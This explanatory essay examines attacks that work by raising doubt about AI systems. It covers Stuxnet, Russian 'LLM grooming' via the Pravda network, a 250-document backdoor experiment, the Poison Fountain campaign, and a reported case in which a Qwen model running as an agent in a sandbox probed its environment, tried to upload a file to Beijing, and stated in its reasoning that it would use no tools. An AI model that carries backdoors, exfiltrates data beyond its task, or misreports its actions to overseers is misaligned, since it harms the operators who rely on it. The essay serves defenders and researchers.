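# Attacks on AI Systems That Work by Raising Doubt

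## How doubt about an AI system can do harm

In a doubt attack, someone tries to do harm by making people distrust a system, whether or not anyone has altered it. The target may be a language model, a computer chip, the company that supplies one of these, or a recording offered as evidence. The harm comes when people who have lost trust switch off a working tool, pay for inspections, buy something worse, or disbelieve a true record. Some people also benefit from the general mistrust by dismissing genuine evidence as fake, which writers on deepfakes call the liar's dividend.

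An ordinary saboteur changes the system, usually hoping nobody will notice, and does harm through the wrong results that follow. Sabotage can also cause doubt if it is discovered, because people then have a reason to distrust everything else from the same source. But a doubt attack needs no access to the system. A forged screenshot or an anonymous post may be enough, which makes such attacks easy to carry out and hard to tell from ordinary criticism. In most recorded cases, nobody has shown that anyone intended to cause the doubt.

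### What there is to be suspicious of

A modern AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a fairly short program that uses them to turn an input into an output. A training program, rather than a person, sets the weights. It starts from arbitrary values, runs the model on many examples, and adjusts the weights a little each time to bring the outputs closer to the desired ones. These examples are called the training data, and for a large language model they amount to trillions of words, most of them copied from the public web. An engineer can read every weight in the finished model without learning how it will behave on an input she has not tried.

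Data poisoning means placing material in a model's training data to change what the model learns. Crude poisoning, such as attaching wrong labels to examples, makes the model worse overall. A more careful attacker plants a backdoor, a hidden behaviour deliberately built into a model or chip to appear only under conditions the attacker chose. The input or condition that activates it is called the trigger. Suppose someone adds photographs of stop signs with a small yellow sticker to a driving system's training set and labels them as speed-limit signs. The finished model may read every ordinary stop sign correctly and misread only those with the sticker. A tester who does not know about the sticker is unlikely to find the fault.

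*Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a memorandum from the Institute for National Security Studies in Tel Aviv, gives military examples of triggers, such as a pattern on an adversary's vehicles or a radio-interference signature that occurs only in a conflict. Neither would ever appear in peacetime testing. Good test results therefore cannot fully clear a model of suspicion, and an accuser can always reply that the testers have not found the trigger yet.

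Few organisations train a large model from scratch. Most rely on a supply chain of data, software, base models, chips and suppliers. Often they start from an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, usually without its training data. They train it further on a smaller set of their own examples (fine-tuning) and build a product around the result. Hershkovitz describes the risk as "one-to-many". A single poisoned dataset or base model can pass its fault to thousands of systems built on it, including analytical tools that intelligence agencies fine-tune in secret. A rumour about a base model also reaches everyone who uses it through this chain, even if the model is clean.

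Hershkovitz also warns that a poisoned forecasting model on a power grid would produce errors that look like ordinary drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as the world moves away from the training data. He worries that operators will miss an attack. Operators who have been told to expect poisoning can also make the opposite mistake and see an attack in any week of bad forecasts.

### Four situations that look alike from outside

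Suppose a bank screens payments with a fraud-detection model built on a downloaded base model, and switches the detector off because of something in the news. Quite different events could have led to that decision.

If an outside researcher has found a real fault, such as payments with a certain reference code passing unchecked, and can show it on demand, the distrust is deserved and switching the model off is right. If a competitor of the supplier has instead invented the fault and sent forged test logs to a journalist, the claim is deliberately false, which makes it a clear case of a doubt attack.

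Someone may also exaggerate a true but minor finding. Suppose researchers find a few hundred pages from a propaganda site in the base model's training data and report no effect on the model's behaviour. Later headlines may still describe the model as "poisoned". Finally, a government agency may issue an honest warning that foreign officials could legally compel the supplier to insert a backdoor. The agency says plainly that it has no evidence this has happened, but the bank switches off the model anyway.

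Each of these mornings costs the bank about the same, but the term "doubt attack" fits only the forged logs, and the exaggeration if it was meant to do damage. Applying the term to the researcher or the agency would be inaccurate, and it could help a supplier hide a real fault by describing its critics as attackers.

Honest and dishonest criticism differ in intent, which leaves little evidence. People who pass on a false claim often believe it, and within a day a lie can spread so far that almost everyone repeating it is honest. A rival who profits from an accusation may also be right. Outsiders usually have only timing and motive to go on, and these fit an honest critic nearly as well as a dishonest one, since both prefer to publish when people are paying attention. Proof generally has to come from inside, through a leaked plan, a record of payment or a participant's account, though participants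 tend to talk years later and in their own favour.

### Why a sensible operator gives in to a rumour

Even a sceptical organisation may abandon a model over a claim that it thinks is probably false, as a short calculation shows.

Let V be what an operator gains by using a model, over and above the next best tool, and let L be what it loses if the model turns out to be compromised. Let p be the probability, in the operator's own judgement, that the model is compromised. Using the model is then worth V minus pL on average, and withdrawing it is worth zero. So the operator keeps the model while

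pL < V, or equivalently p < V/L.

Suppose V is $2 million and L is $500 million, so the threshold V/L is 0.4%. If the operator starts with p at 0.1%, the expected loss is $500,000. That is less than the $2 million gain, so the operator keeps the model.

Now the operator hears a rumour that the model is compromised. How much this should raise p depends on the rumour's likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the suspicion is true than if it is false. Suppose the operator judges that such a rumour is ten times more likely to arise about a compromised model than about a clean one. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence, then multiplies the odds by ten, from 1:999 to 10:999. This raises p to 10/1,009, or about 1%, and the expected loss to just under $5 million. The operator withdraws the model, and on these numbers it is right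 to do so, even though it judges the model 99% likely to be clean. A likelihood ratio only a little above 4 would also have justified withdrawing it.

If V and the starting probability stay the same, a rumour that raises the probability tenfold changes the decision only when L is between roughly $200 million and $2 billion. Below that range, the operator would keep running the model despite the rumour. Above it, the operator would not have been running the model in the first place. The vulnerable systems are therefore those already fairly near the threshold at which the operator would stop using them. A good substitute lowers that threshold, because V is only the model's advantage over the next best tool. This makes the model easier to dislodge, as an accuser who sells the substitute will know.

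The most obvious cost is the lost use of the model, here worth $2 million. Checking the model also costs money. If certainty about it were for sale, the operator would have paid up to about $500,000 before the rumour and nearly $2 million afterwards. No real inspection gives certainty, and how much a test result should change p depends on how often the test is wrong. Replacing the model requires a new contract, new integration work and time for staff to learn the new system, all of which add to the expense. The replacement also has its own p, which a hurried buyer may not have investigated.

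A later harm is that people ignore real warnings. The likelihood ratio of ten depended on rumours about clean models being rare. Say rumours arise for 20% of compromised models and 2% of clean ones. Now suppose adversaries learn that rumours work, and give every model, compromised or not, an additional 10% chance of becoming the subject of one. Rumours then arise for 28% of compromised models and 11.8% of clean ones, and the likelihood ratio falls to about 2.4. The same rumour now raises p only to 0.24%, so the operator keeps the model. If the model is compromised, the operator has ignored a correct warning and stands to lose $500 million.

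All of this is deduction from uncertain inputs. Nobody has good figures for how many deployed models are compromised. An official who would be blamed for a disaster but get no credit for an uneventful year may also withdraw a model when the probability that it is compromised is well below the threshold.

### Farewell and Stuxnet

Intelligence services considered using suspicion as a weapon long before they had to deal with AI systems. In 1981 French intelligence obtained about 4,000 KGB documents from Vladimir Vetrov, a Soviet officer code-named Farewell. The documents showed how Line X, the KGB's collectors of scientific secrets, had been taking Western technology, and what they still wanted. In January 1982 Gus Weiss, an official on President Reagan's National Security Council staff, proposed to the head of the CIA that the United States supply altered versions of those items, which would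 look genuine on arrival but fail later. Weiss writes in *The Farewell Dossier* that this would be a rare operation that would succeed even if the Soviets discovered it, because their suspicion would probably lead them to "question and reject everything" that Line X had collected.

Weiss writes that doctored chips then ended up in Soviet military equipment, and that defective plans disrupted chemical plants and a tractor factory. But he also writes that the Soviets never detected the programme. If so, the operation never tested his expectation that it would cause general suspicion. Weiss's article does not support the common retelling of Farewell, in which the doctored supply discredited everything the Soviets had acquired.

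There are also reasons to doubt the rest of the story. Weiss was judging his own idea when he called it a great success. The best-known episode, a huge explosion in Siberia attributed to a sabotaged pipeline, reached a wide public through William Safire's column in the Taipei Times (2004). Safire mentions that Weiss had worked down the hall from him in the Nixon administration. Weiss's own list of results includes flawed turbines on a gas pipeline but no explosion. The journalist Alex French later re-examined the affair and found it murky, according to a summary of his work reposted on a blog as *The Secret History of Cold War* (2020).

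Weiss's account does include one case in which doubt caused harm that nobody had planned. In 1985 the French president, François Mitterrand, came to suspect that Vetrov had been a CIA plant, sent to test whether France would share the material. Weiss calls this suspicion mistaken, but Mitterrand dismissed the head of the French service because of it.

Stuxnet was a computer worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next. It took over industrial controllers at Natanz, the Iranian plant where thousands of centrifuges enriched uranium. It broke physical equipment, so it was not purely a doubt attack. Sanger (2012), in *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran*, attributed it to the United States and Israel, citing anonymous officials. One of the planners told him they had expected the Iranians to blame "bad parts, or bad engineering, or just incompetence". Another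 participant said the failures were meant to make the engineers "feel they were stupid".

Sanger's account of the Iranian response shows that a victim's own precautions can cause much of the harm. When a few centrifuges failed, the operators shut down whole stands of 164 machines to look for sabotage. Inspectors' cameras showed that they had also removed centrifuges that had seemed to be working well, and one official said that people had lost their jobs. People at the International Atomic Energy Agency also heard that the Iranians no longer trusted their instruments and had posted staff inside the plant to radio back what they saw, but this often-repeated story is hearsay.

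Langner (2013) reached a similar view of the aim in *To Kill a Centrifuge* by analysing the code. He argues that the attackers could have wrecked the plant but chose to wear it down. The later version of the worm ran the rotors at 84,600 revolutions a minute, a third above their normal speed, for fifteen minutes. About a month later it slowed them almost to a stop and sped them up again. It left the plant's protection system working, although a small piece of code from the earlier version would have disabled it. Iran had about 5,000 spare centrifuges, so destroying the 4,000 in operation would have delayed the programme by no more than the two years that Langner estimates for Stuxnet. He thinks the slow method had the further advantage of making the Iranians' control systems "appear beyond their understanding". His firm, the Langner Group, commented on Sanger's report that the element of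 psychological warfare made a lot of sense.

The agreement is encouraging, but Langner is inferring a motive from the worm's code, and Sanger's sources were proud of their work and, as Langner notes, eager to boast about it. They also got at least one detail wrong or simplified it. An American official praised the worm for sending normal readings to the control room during an attack, but Langner found this recording and playback only in the earlier version, which raised the gas pressure and did not change the rotor speed.

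Even the damage is uncertain. Sanger dates the loss of nearly 1,000 centrifuges to a few weeks after the worm became public in the summer of 2010. The Institute for Science and International Security dates the replacement of about 1,000 centrifuges to late 2009 or early 2010, in an analysis that D'Ascanio (2015) reprints with Sanger's article in a Red Cross teaching case. The Institute considers Stuxnet a reasonable explanation but notes that these centrifuges often broke anyway.

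Researchers have since found an older case. The Hacker News (2026) reported on fast16, malware from 2005 that the security company SentinelOne had analysed. It tampered with high-precision calculation software and spread itself to produce equivalent errors across a whole facility. An engineer who repeated a calculation on a colleague's computer might have got the same wrong answer and begun to doubt the physics or herself. Schneier (2026), in *Fast16 Malware*, considers it almost certainly the work of a state, probably the United States, and says it was used in Iran. The tampering was real here as well. It is hard to tell from the code alone whether its creators wanted the confusion for its own sake or only as cover.

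### Being thought larger than one is

Langner also suggests that someone among the Stuxnet attackers may have seen a benefit in discovery, because it would show the world what such weapons could do, and they can't be displayed at a military parade. He leaves open whether anyone planned it that way. Influence operations illustrate the same idea more clearly and need hardly any capability.

In a 2021 threat report on influence operations, Facebook (now Meta) used the term "perception hacking" for attempts to gain influence by seeming to be everywhere and relying on the public's existing fear of manipulation. Its main example is the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that ran fake social-media accounts. In the last hours before the 2018 US midterm elections, the agency put up a website where it claimed to control thousands of fake accounts, enough to sway the result. As evidence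 it listed around a hundred Instagram accounts, most of them new. Those accounts could have persuaded very few voters of anything, but the agency hoped people would hear of the claim and distrust the election.

Groups can use the same tactic against AI systems as against elections. A group that has put a few pages into one public dataset, or none, can claim to have poisoned every major chatbot. In the calculation above, the claim succeeds if operators give it a likelihood ratio a little over four, even if the group has poisoned nothing. Honest researchers who find a small operation and publicise it in alarming terms help it spread doubt, but if they keep quiet, users lose a warning that they may need. The best available course is probably to report the operation with its measured size and effect, and to say so when nobody has measured the effect.

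### Lost trust as a goal in itself

Some military writers now recommend causing such distrust. Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer writing in a personal capacity, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025) that the United States should covertly poison the training data of its adversaries' military AI. To the objection that an adversary might keep using a damaged system, he answers that the strategic benefit would then lie in "eroding adversary confidence" and making miscalculation more likely. Commanders who mistrust their targeting software might return to slower, human decisions. He adds that poisoning is cheap, while finding and repairing it is expensive. He concedes that such operations could wear down trust in AI around the world, but thinks national security justifies them.

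Conti proposes real poisoning, with doubt as an added benefit to the attacker. But a published proposal may give a foreign defence ministry reason for suspicion before anyone has poisoned anything.

In a memorandum dated April 2026 and posted by the INSS in July, Hershkovitz lists two strategic dangers that poisoning poses for defenders. One is that corrupted systems will lead people to wrong judgements. The other is that "even the suspicion of poisoning degrades confidence", whether or not a system has been corrupted. Leaders then slow their decisions, overrule automated systems or abandon AI tools altogether, and so lose speed and analytical advantage. He writes that in a competition between states, this loss of confidence gives the adversary the initiative. He advises defenders to assume that some poisoning will happen and to prepare procedures for working while a system's integrity is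 in doubt. This is also sound advice against rumours, since an organisation with a fallback loses less by hesitating.

The memorandum offers little evidence that suspicion has these effects. For the sentence about leaders, Hershkovitz cites Conti's essay, a study by the US Department of Homeland Security, and *Allies and Artificial Intelligence* (2020) by Erik Lin-Greenberg. Conti writes about what mistrust might do. Lin-Greenberg writes about military alliances, arguing that leaders may lack confidence in AI that nobody can explain to them, and that adversaries could use AI to spread misinformation that divides allies. Both arguments are plausible, but they are about what could happen. The nearest thing to an observed case is still Natanz, where stands were closed and centrifuges discarded, but the sabotage there was real. Hershkovitz himself lists how organisations respond to suspected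 poisoning as a subject for future research.

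## Suspected poisoning: the Pravda network, Poison Fountain and Nightshade

At Natanz the attackers broke machines, and the operators' loss of confidence was at most a bonus. An attack on a learning system can be designed to succeed only once the user gives up on the system. Researchers demonstrated this on a spam filter in 2008, long before anyone accused a propaganda network of corrupting chatbots.

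### A spam filter not worth keeping

In that early experiment, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, attacked SpamBayes, a free spam filter with more than 700,000 downloads. SpamBayes learns from mail already sorted into spam and legitimate messages. It scores each word by how often it has appeared in spam, then combines the scores of the most informative words in a new message to label it spam, legitimate or unsure. The researchers assumed that an organisation would retrain the filter every week or so on the mail it had received, so anyone who could email the organisation could add to its training data.

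The attack emails contained a whole English dictionary of 98,568 words. The filter correctly learned that these emails were spam, but it also learned to treat the ordinary words in them as signs of spam, so it began to hide legitimate messages. In a training set of 10,000 messages, 101 attack emails (1%) lowered accuracy so much that the researchers judged the filter useless to most users. A user who then switched it off would see all the advertisements it had been blocking, which is what a spammer wants.

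The 1% figure understates the size of the attack because each attack email was very long. At 2% of messages, one version of the attack contained 6.4 times as much text as all the genuine mail together. The experiment also had no human users, so the researchers inferred that people would switch the filter off. That inference is safe for a filter that hides real mail, and users would be right to distrust it. A doubt attack would aim for the same result by persuading people that a working filter was losing their mail.

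Nelson and colleagues also tested a defence. They trained small filters with and without each suspect email and counted how many legitimate messages the email caused the filter to misclassify. Every dictionary email did more damage than any of the 120 ordinary spam messages in the test, so a simple threshold caught all the dictionary emails and flagged nothing else. The defence failed against a narrower attack, in which, for example, a dishonest contractor fills spam with competitors' names and products so that the filter will block their bids. It failed because the damage appears only when the bid arrives. The defence also requires retraining the filter for each suspect email. This takes moments for a filter trained on twenty messages, but nobody can retrain a large language model for each page of its training data.

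### What people said about the Pravda network

Pravda (Russian for "truth") is a network of websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) put its size at 150 sites, about 40 of them in Russian with addresses that refer to regions of Ukraine. The network published some 3.6 million articles in 2024. Yet it has a rather small audience, which had long puzzled researchers, according to an opinion article reposted as QOSHE's *Is Russia really ‘grooming’ Western AI?*

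In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, argued that the network was probably writing for AI systems rather than people, and warned that its articles were likely to be flooding the training data of large language models (LLMs). This became known as "LLM grooming". A month later NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, published an audit of ten leading chatbots in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025). According to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*, the chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33.5% of answers, identified them as disinformation in 48.2%, and were inconclusive in 18.2%.

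These are percentages of answers to questions about false claims that NewsGuard had already traced to the network. They don't show how often chatbots repeat Russian propaganda in ordinary use. That must be far rarer, since most people ask about other things.

The audit also left open how the claims had reached the chatbots. If a model learned a claim in training, the claim is in its weights and is hard to remove. But many chatbots also use retrieval, which means they search the web when someone asks a question and write their answer from the pages they find. An operator can keep a bad site out of those answers by blocking it, without changing the model. Sadeghi and Blachez wrote that the network was infiltrating the "retrieved data" of chatbots, though they also described the chatbots as infected. The next day, the headline of Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data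 to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) referred to training data instead, which implied a problem that might require a new model to fix.

People often confuse poisoned training data with misleading search results. In *Poisoning AI Training Data*, Schneier quotes a writer who spent twenty minutes writing a web page that named him the best hot-dog eater among technology journalists and cited a championship that does not exist. Less than 24 hours later, leading chatbots were repeating the claim. Schneier presents this as an example of poisoned training data, but developers do not retrain their models overnight on a single website. Search fully explains the result, because the chatbots could look up the page and nobody else had written about the subject.

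### Grooming or a lack of other sources

A data void is a topic on which little reliable material exists. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, 2025), Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues tested whether voids could explain the links to Pravda. On 22 April 2025 they put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2. Five came from NewsGuard's report, three concerned well-known falsehoods that the press had widely debunked, and five matched obscure stories that appeared only on Pravda sites. They asked each chatbot every question four times in Manchester and four times in Bern, which gave 416 answers.

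Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) linked to a Pravda site. Fourteen of the links came in reply to NewsGuard's questions, 20 in reply to the obscure ones, and none in reply to questions about well-known falsehoods. The researchers argue that links should have appeared across all kinds of question if the network had corrupted the chatbots broadly. They conclude that the chatbots cited Pravda where a search found little else.

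They also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of questions or its rules for classifying answers, for using obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, and for counting some answers that flagged a claim as false among those that repeated it. NewsGuard did report debunked claims as a separate category, so the last criticism must be about how it sorted individual answers, which outsiders cannot check without the rules. The gap between 33% and 5% may also reflect different questions and a different selection of chatbots.

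The study explains the links better than it explains the false answers. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim, so the other 17 of the 21 false answers had some other source. Gemini's rate of 13.5% works out to 14 of the 21, but nearly all the links to Pravda came from Copilot. A model that had learned a falsehood in training could repeat it without any link, so a count of links can't rule out poisoned training data. The researchers also concede that they can't rule out that the chatbots made up the false claims, or that a campaign targeted particular data voids. Grooming and data voids fit together quite well as explanations. *Talking points*, an investigation for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), describes grooming as an attempt to influence chatbots by targeting data voids.

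Alyukov and colleagues reply that Pravda translates everything it can find, whether or not Western media have covered it, and that a network targeting voids would be more selective. This is a fair argument about intent, but it matters less to users, who get the same false answer whether the network filled the void deliberately or by accident.

In November 2025 the University of Technology Sydney published an informal check. Its author tried two of NewsGuard's questions on ChatGPT and Copilot, and both chatbots called the claims false.

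UTS (2025) describes this check as anecdotal. A developer may also have corrected those specific answers after NewsGuard publicised them. Companies have since replaced the chatbots tested in both larger studies, so the 33% and 5% figures don't describe current products.

### Who gained from the alarm

NewsGuard's report quotes John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist living in Moscow, who told a conference of Russian officials that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". Sadeghi and Blachez wrote that their audit validated his promise, an endorsement that would help anyone seeking money from those officials. Alyukov and colleagues note that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to confuse researchers and justify their budgets. They add that panic about disinformation can lower trust in the media and make people more sceptical of credible reporting.

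This resembles the perception hacking that Facebook described, but the evidence is weaker. The Internet Research Agency made the boasts itself, whereas outside researchers made most of the claims about Pravda. No leaked plan or participant's account shows that the network's operators wanted the alarm, and neither audit measured whether people came to trust chatbots less. The operators probably benefited from the publicity, but that would not make NewsGuard's warning dishonest or show that the network was built to provoke it.

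The alarm reached at least one developer, the Latvian company Tilde. In *TildeOpen LLM*, Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026) describe the open-weight model for 34 European languages that they built there. They cite NewsGuard's one-third figure as one reason for filtering Russian text especially strictly, but don't mention that it applied only to questions about known false claims. They had other good reasons, since EU law bans several Russian state outlets and Russian law punishes public opposition to the war in Ukraine, which leaves Russian-language writing about the war one-sided.

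### What the 2026 audits found

An auditor can also look for the network's articles in the data that developers use. Many models are trained on Common Crawl, a public web archive whose monthly releases each hold about two billion items. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), reports that Common Crawl held 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. Even 40,000 items would be only 0.002% of a single monthly release.

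An article's presence in the archive does not prove that any model learned from it. DFRLab tested whether Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large open-weight model from Meta, would continue known propaganda articles word for word when given their opening sentences. It could not run a meaningful test for Pravda, because Meta's training data ended in December 2023 and the network wrote most of its articles later. The model reproduced nearly all of an article by the Russian state outlet RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times in 2023. But DFRLab could extract nothing from a site belonging to Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, even though the archive held nearly 10,000 of its pages.

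The test cannot show whether Meta's filters removed the Doppelgänger pages or the model learned from them without memorising the wording. A chatbot that can recite an article when given its first sentence also may not assert the article's contents to someone who asks about Ukraine. DFRLab acknowledges several of these limits, but still concludes that training data "has already been compromised" and that the Pravda articles will almost certainly skew future answers. Its evidence supports the narrower finding that some state propaganda passed through one developer's filters before 2024.

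### The 250-document experiment

The small share of Pravda articles in Common Crawl became less reassuring in October 2025, when the AI company Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, published a large experiment on poisoning. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes 72 models trained from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The larger models were trained on proportionally more clean text. The largest were trained on 260 billion tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model processes.

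The researchers planted a backdoor that makes a model write gibberish after a particular keyword. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the keyword, then random tokens. They measured success by how much less predictable the model's output became when the keyword appeared. With 100 poisoned documents the backdoor failed, but with 250 it worked at every model size. Without the keyword, the models wrote normally.

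Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control some percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. For the largest model in this study, that would mean 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length used here. The 250 poisoned documents came to 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the total. In smaller experiments, too, the number of poisoned documents mattered more than their share. In one, the backdoor made a model switch from English to German. In another, the team poisoned the fine-tuning examples so that a model complied with harmful requests when a trigger was present.

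Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors planted in the main training run survive the later training that turns a model into a safe assistant. In its account of the work, Anthropic adds that nobody knows whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. Earlier studies had found it harder to make a model plant backdoors in code or bypass safety rules than to make it produce gibberish. Llama 3.1 405B, the model DFRLab tested, has about thirty times as many parameters as the largest model in Souly and colleagues' experiment.

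The experiment also did not test whether 250 documents can make a model treat a false claim as true, which is what people accuse Pravda of attempting. That is probably harder, because a false story about the war in Ukraine competes with everything else in the training data about the war. In the experiment, no other document used the keyword, so nothing contradicted the poisoned documents. The keyword was in effect an artificial data void, and a small number of documents might have a comparable effect on a real topic that nobody else has covered. This is a testable guess.

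Reports of the result often leave out these limits. DFRLab wrote that 250 documents can compromise the answers of "even very large (13B parameters) and highly capable models". A 13-billion-parameter model is small by current standards, and the answers went wrong only after the keyword appeared.

Even with its limits, the experiment makes any claim of poisoning more believable. Developers could once dismiss a small group's boast by arguing that nobody could write enough documents, but now they have to consider whether the group could have got 250 pages into the data. This may justify a higher starting probability for models trained on web text in the operator's calculation from the previous section, but it isn't evidence that anyone has poisoned a particular model.

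Anthropic defends publication by describing poisoning as "somewhat defense-favored", because the attacker has to choose the documents first and the defender can then inspect both the data and the finished model. It also argues that attackers struggle mainly to get their pages into a training set, so knowing how many they need helps them little. Both points are reasonable, but only a defender who has the data and knows roughly what to look for has this advantage.

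### Poisoning announced in public

Outsiders have to infer the purpose of the Pravda network, but the people behind Poison Fountain, a campaign that began in 2026, state theirs on its website. According to Futurism, they say they regard machine intelligence as a threat to humanity and want to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". They ask website owners to add links that lead AI companies' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, to poisoned material.

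According to The Register's *AI insiders seek to poison the data that feeds them*, the October experiment inspired the campaign. The article says the research showed that a few malicious documents can degrade a model's quality. This is not quite what the researchers found, since their models worked normally until the keyword appeared. The experiment gives no reason to think that 250 documents would be enough to damage a model's general performance.

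An anonymous source told The Register that the campaign's members work for major US AI companies. If true, this would be worrying, because an employee may be able to add material to a training set without relying on a crawler. But even if false, the claim helps the campaign by giving companies a reason to suspect their own staff. The announcement proves intent to harm but cannot prove any effect on a model. A developer that takes it seriously has to check its data whether or not any model has been affected.

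Nightshade is a tool for artists, developed at the University of Chicago. It makes barely visible changes to an image so that an image-generating model trained on it learns as though the picture showed something else. Its developers say they want to make training on unlicensed images expensive enough that companies find it worthwhile to pay for licences. TechRadar's *The poison AI movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes Nightshade as part of a broader movement to spoil training data, and points out that AI companies filter and review their data long before it becomes part of a model.

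Filtering does not defeat the stated aim, because filtering also costs money. As an invented example, suppose a company has collected 100 million images without permission, and artists have treated one in 10,000 of them. The company can't identify the treated images by eye, so it has to scan the whole collection. If its detector finds 95% of the treated images and wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones, it will flag 9,500 treated images and about a million clean ones. About 99% of the images the company discards will be clean, though a better detector would waste fewer. If no images had been treated but the company believed some had, it would still pay for the same scan and lose about a million clean images.

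Nightshade therefore works partly through doubt, even though the alterations are real. Whether it is an attack depends on one's view of the unlicensed copying. The artists are altering their own work and saying so, and a company can avoid the expense by using images it has licensed. The deterrent depends on the announcement, since a company that had never heard of Nightshade would have no reason to pay for a scan or a licence until its model went wrong.

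### When someone says the data are poisoned

A developer who receives such a claim about a chatbot should first ask the same questions with web search turned off. If the false answers disappear, the problem probably lies in retrieval, and the developer can block the sites that day with little effort. Blocking is only a partial fix, however. Techdirt's *Automated ‘Pravda’ Propaganda Network Retooled To Embed Pro-Russian Narratives* quotes NewsGuard's observation that the network keeps adding domains and that the same falsehoods also appear on the sites it copies.

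If the answers remain, the developer needs to search the training data. In *The Digital Poisoners*, Brandizzi, who works on training data for language models, first searched Common Crawl for web addresses containing "pravda". This was too crude, partly because unrelated newspapers such as Ukrainska Pravda use the word, so Brandizzi assembled a list of 306 domains from published research. Such a search works only if the accuser names a source and the developer has the training data, which a company building on someone else's open-weight model usually lacks. The next best evidence would be the original developer's records or a scan of the model itself, and both have limits that later sections explain.

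Filtering by content can catch material that a blocklist of sites misses, but it makes more mistakes. For *SWARM* (Tonneau, Dubey et al., 2026), trained readers judged whether 2,183 search results in nine languages supported recurring Russian propaganda narratives. A blocklist missed most of the documents that did, because many were on mainstream sites. The best language model scored 0.73 on F1, a measure that combines the share of propaganda a filter finds with the share of its flags that are correct. If both shares were 0.73, the filter would miss 27% of the propaganda, and 27% of the documents it removed would not be propaganda. Smaller language models tended to flag documents merely for discussing the topic.

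Tilde's developers deliberately accepted that kind of error. After blocking banned and blacklisted sites, Bergmanis and colleagues sorted the remaining Russian documents into 200 groups by topic and deleted the groups whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT issues. This removed about 5% of the Russian documents, presumably including honest ones. They acknowledge that the strict filtering may have left the model with less social and cultural nuance, and that some propaganda probably remains. They could not afford to train comparison models, so they don't know how much the filtering helped.

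Retraining is the most expensive response. Bergmanis and colleagues report that training their 30-billion-parameter model took about 1.5 million GPU-hours (hours of work by a single graphics processor). At an assumed price of $2 an hour, repeating the training would cost $3 million in computing alone, and larger models cost much more. The developer would also have to remove the poison first, because the new model would probably learn the same backdoor from the same data.

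Further training on clean text may be a cheaper alternative to the full retrain that DFRLab calls the only fix. When Souly and colleagues continued training their language-switching models this way, the backdoor slowly weakened. They ran at least 1,700 further steps, a little over 1% of the original model's full training. The speed varied with how they had mixed in the poison. A developer who doesn't know the trigger could do the extra training and still be unable to check whether the backdoor was gone.

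The remaining choice is to keep the model and accept the risk. This can be sensible when the accuser offers no reproducible example and the model can do little harm. A backdoor that made a customer-service chatbot produce gibberish would interrupt service, but staff would notice at once. The same uncertainty is much harder to accept in a model that approves payments or writes security software, where a wrong output can look normal.

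## A suspected backdoor: Cohere's report on Alibaba's Qwen

In October 2026, the Canadian company Cohere asked Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to write a security rule. Cohere reported in a post of 26 October, *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model*, that the model had instead tried to upload a file to a storage address in Beijing. Cohere raised the possibility that someone had built the behaviour in on purpose, but said it could not tell.

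Alibaba had released the model in August, and by late October users had downloaded it more than three million times from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, according to KIberblick's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026). Cohere had an interest in the matter because it sells competing models to businesses and governments. Bot Mutiny's *Cohere Says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Model Tried to Upload a File* (2026) notes that Cohere's post also promoted those models and a security business it was setting up.

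Cohere challenged the common assumption that running an open-weight model on a company's own servers prevents its data from getting out. This is true if the model only returns text to its user, but may be false if the model is an agent, meaning that it is connected to software that carries out its commands. An agent on a machine with internet access can send files anywhere.

### The upload attempt

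Cohere ran the model as an agent inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with no internet access. The task came from CTI-REALM, a set of tests from Microsoft based on the work security analysts do. The model had to write a rule to detect someone downloading and running a malicious script.

Instead, the model listed the files in a temporary folder, checked which file-transfer programs were available and read the network settings, according to Constantin (2026) in *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen model tried to send a file to Beijing*. It then tried to upload a short test string to an Alibaba Cloud storage address in Beijing and checked whether the upload had worked. The sandbox blocked the connection. Franzen (2026) reports in *Cohere's test caught an open source Qwen3.8 model trying to 'phone home'* that the string was fixed text and included none of the information the model had just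 looked up.

Qwen writes out its reasoning before it acts, and in this case the reasoning stated that it would use no tools. This looks like a lie, but the model may have lost track of what it was doing, since its reasoning also referred to an earlier conversation that had never taken place (a detail KIberblick takes from The Register). An operator watching only the written reasoning would have missed the upload. Cohere advises checking the commands themselves.

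Cohere reported the behaviour in fewer than one in 100,000 calls across its tests, where a call is roughly one step in an agent's work. When the researchers reran the same prompt from the start, the model wrote a correct detection rule. Cohere added that a service handling ten million agent steps a week could still have up to 100 such calls.

### Finishing a command that someone else began

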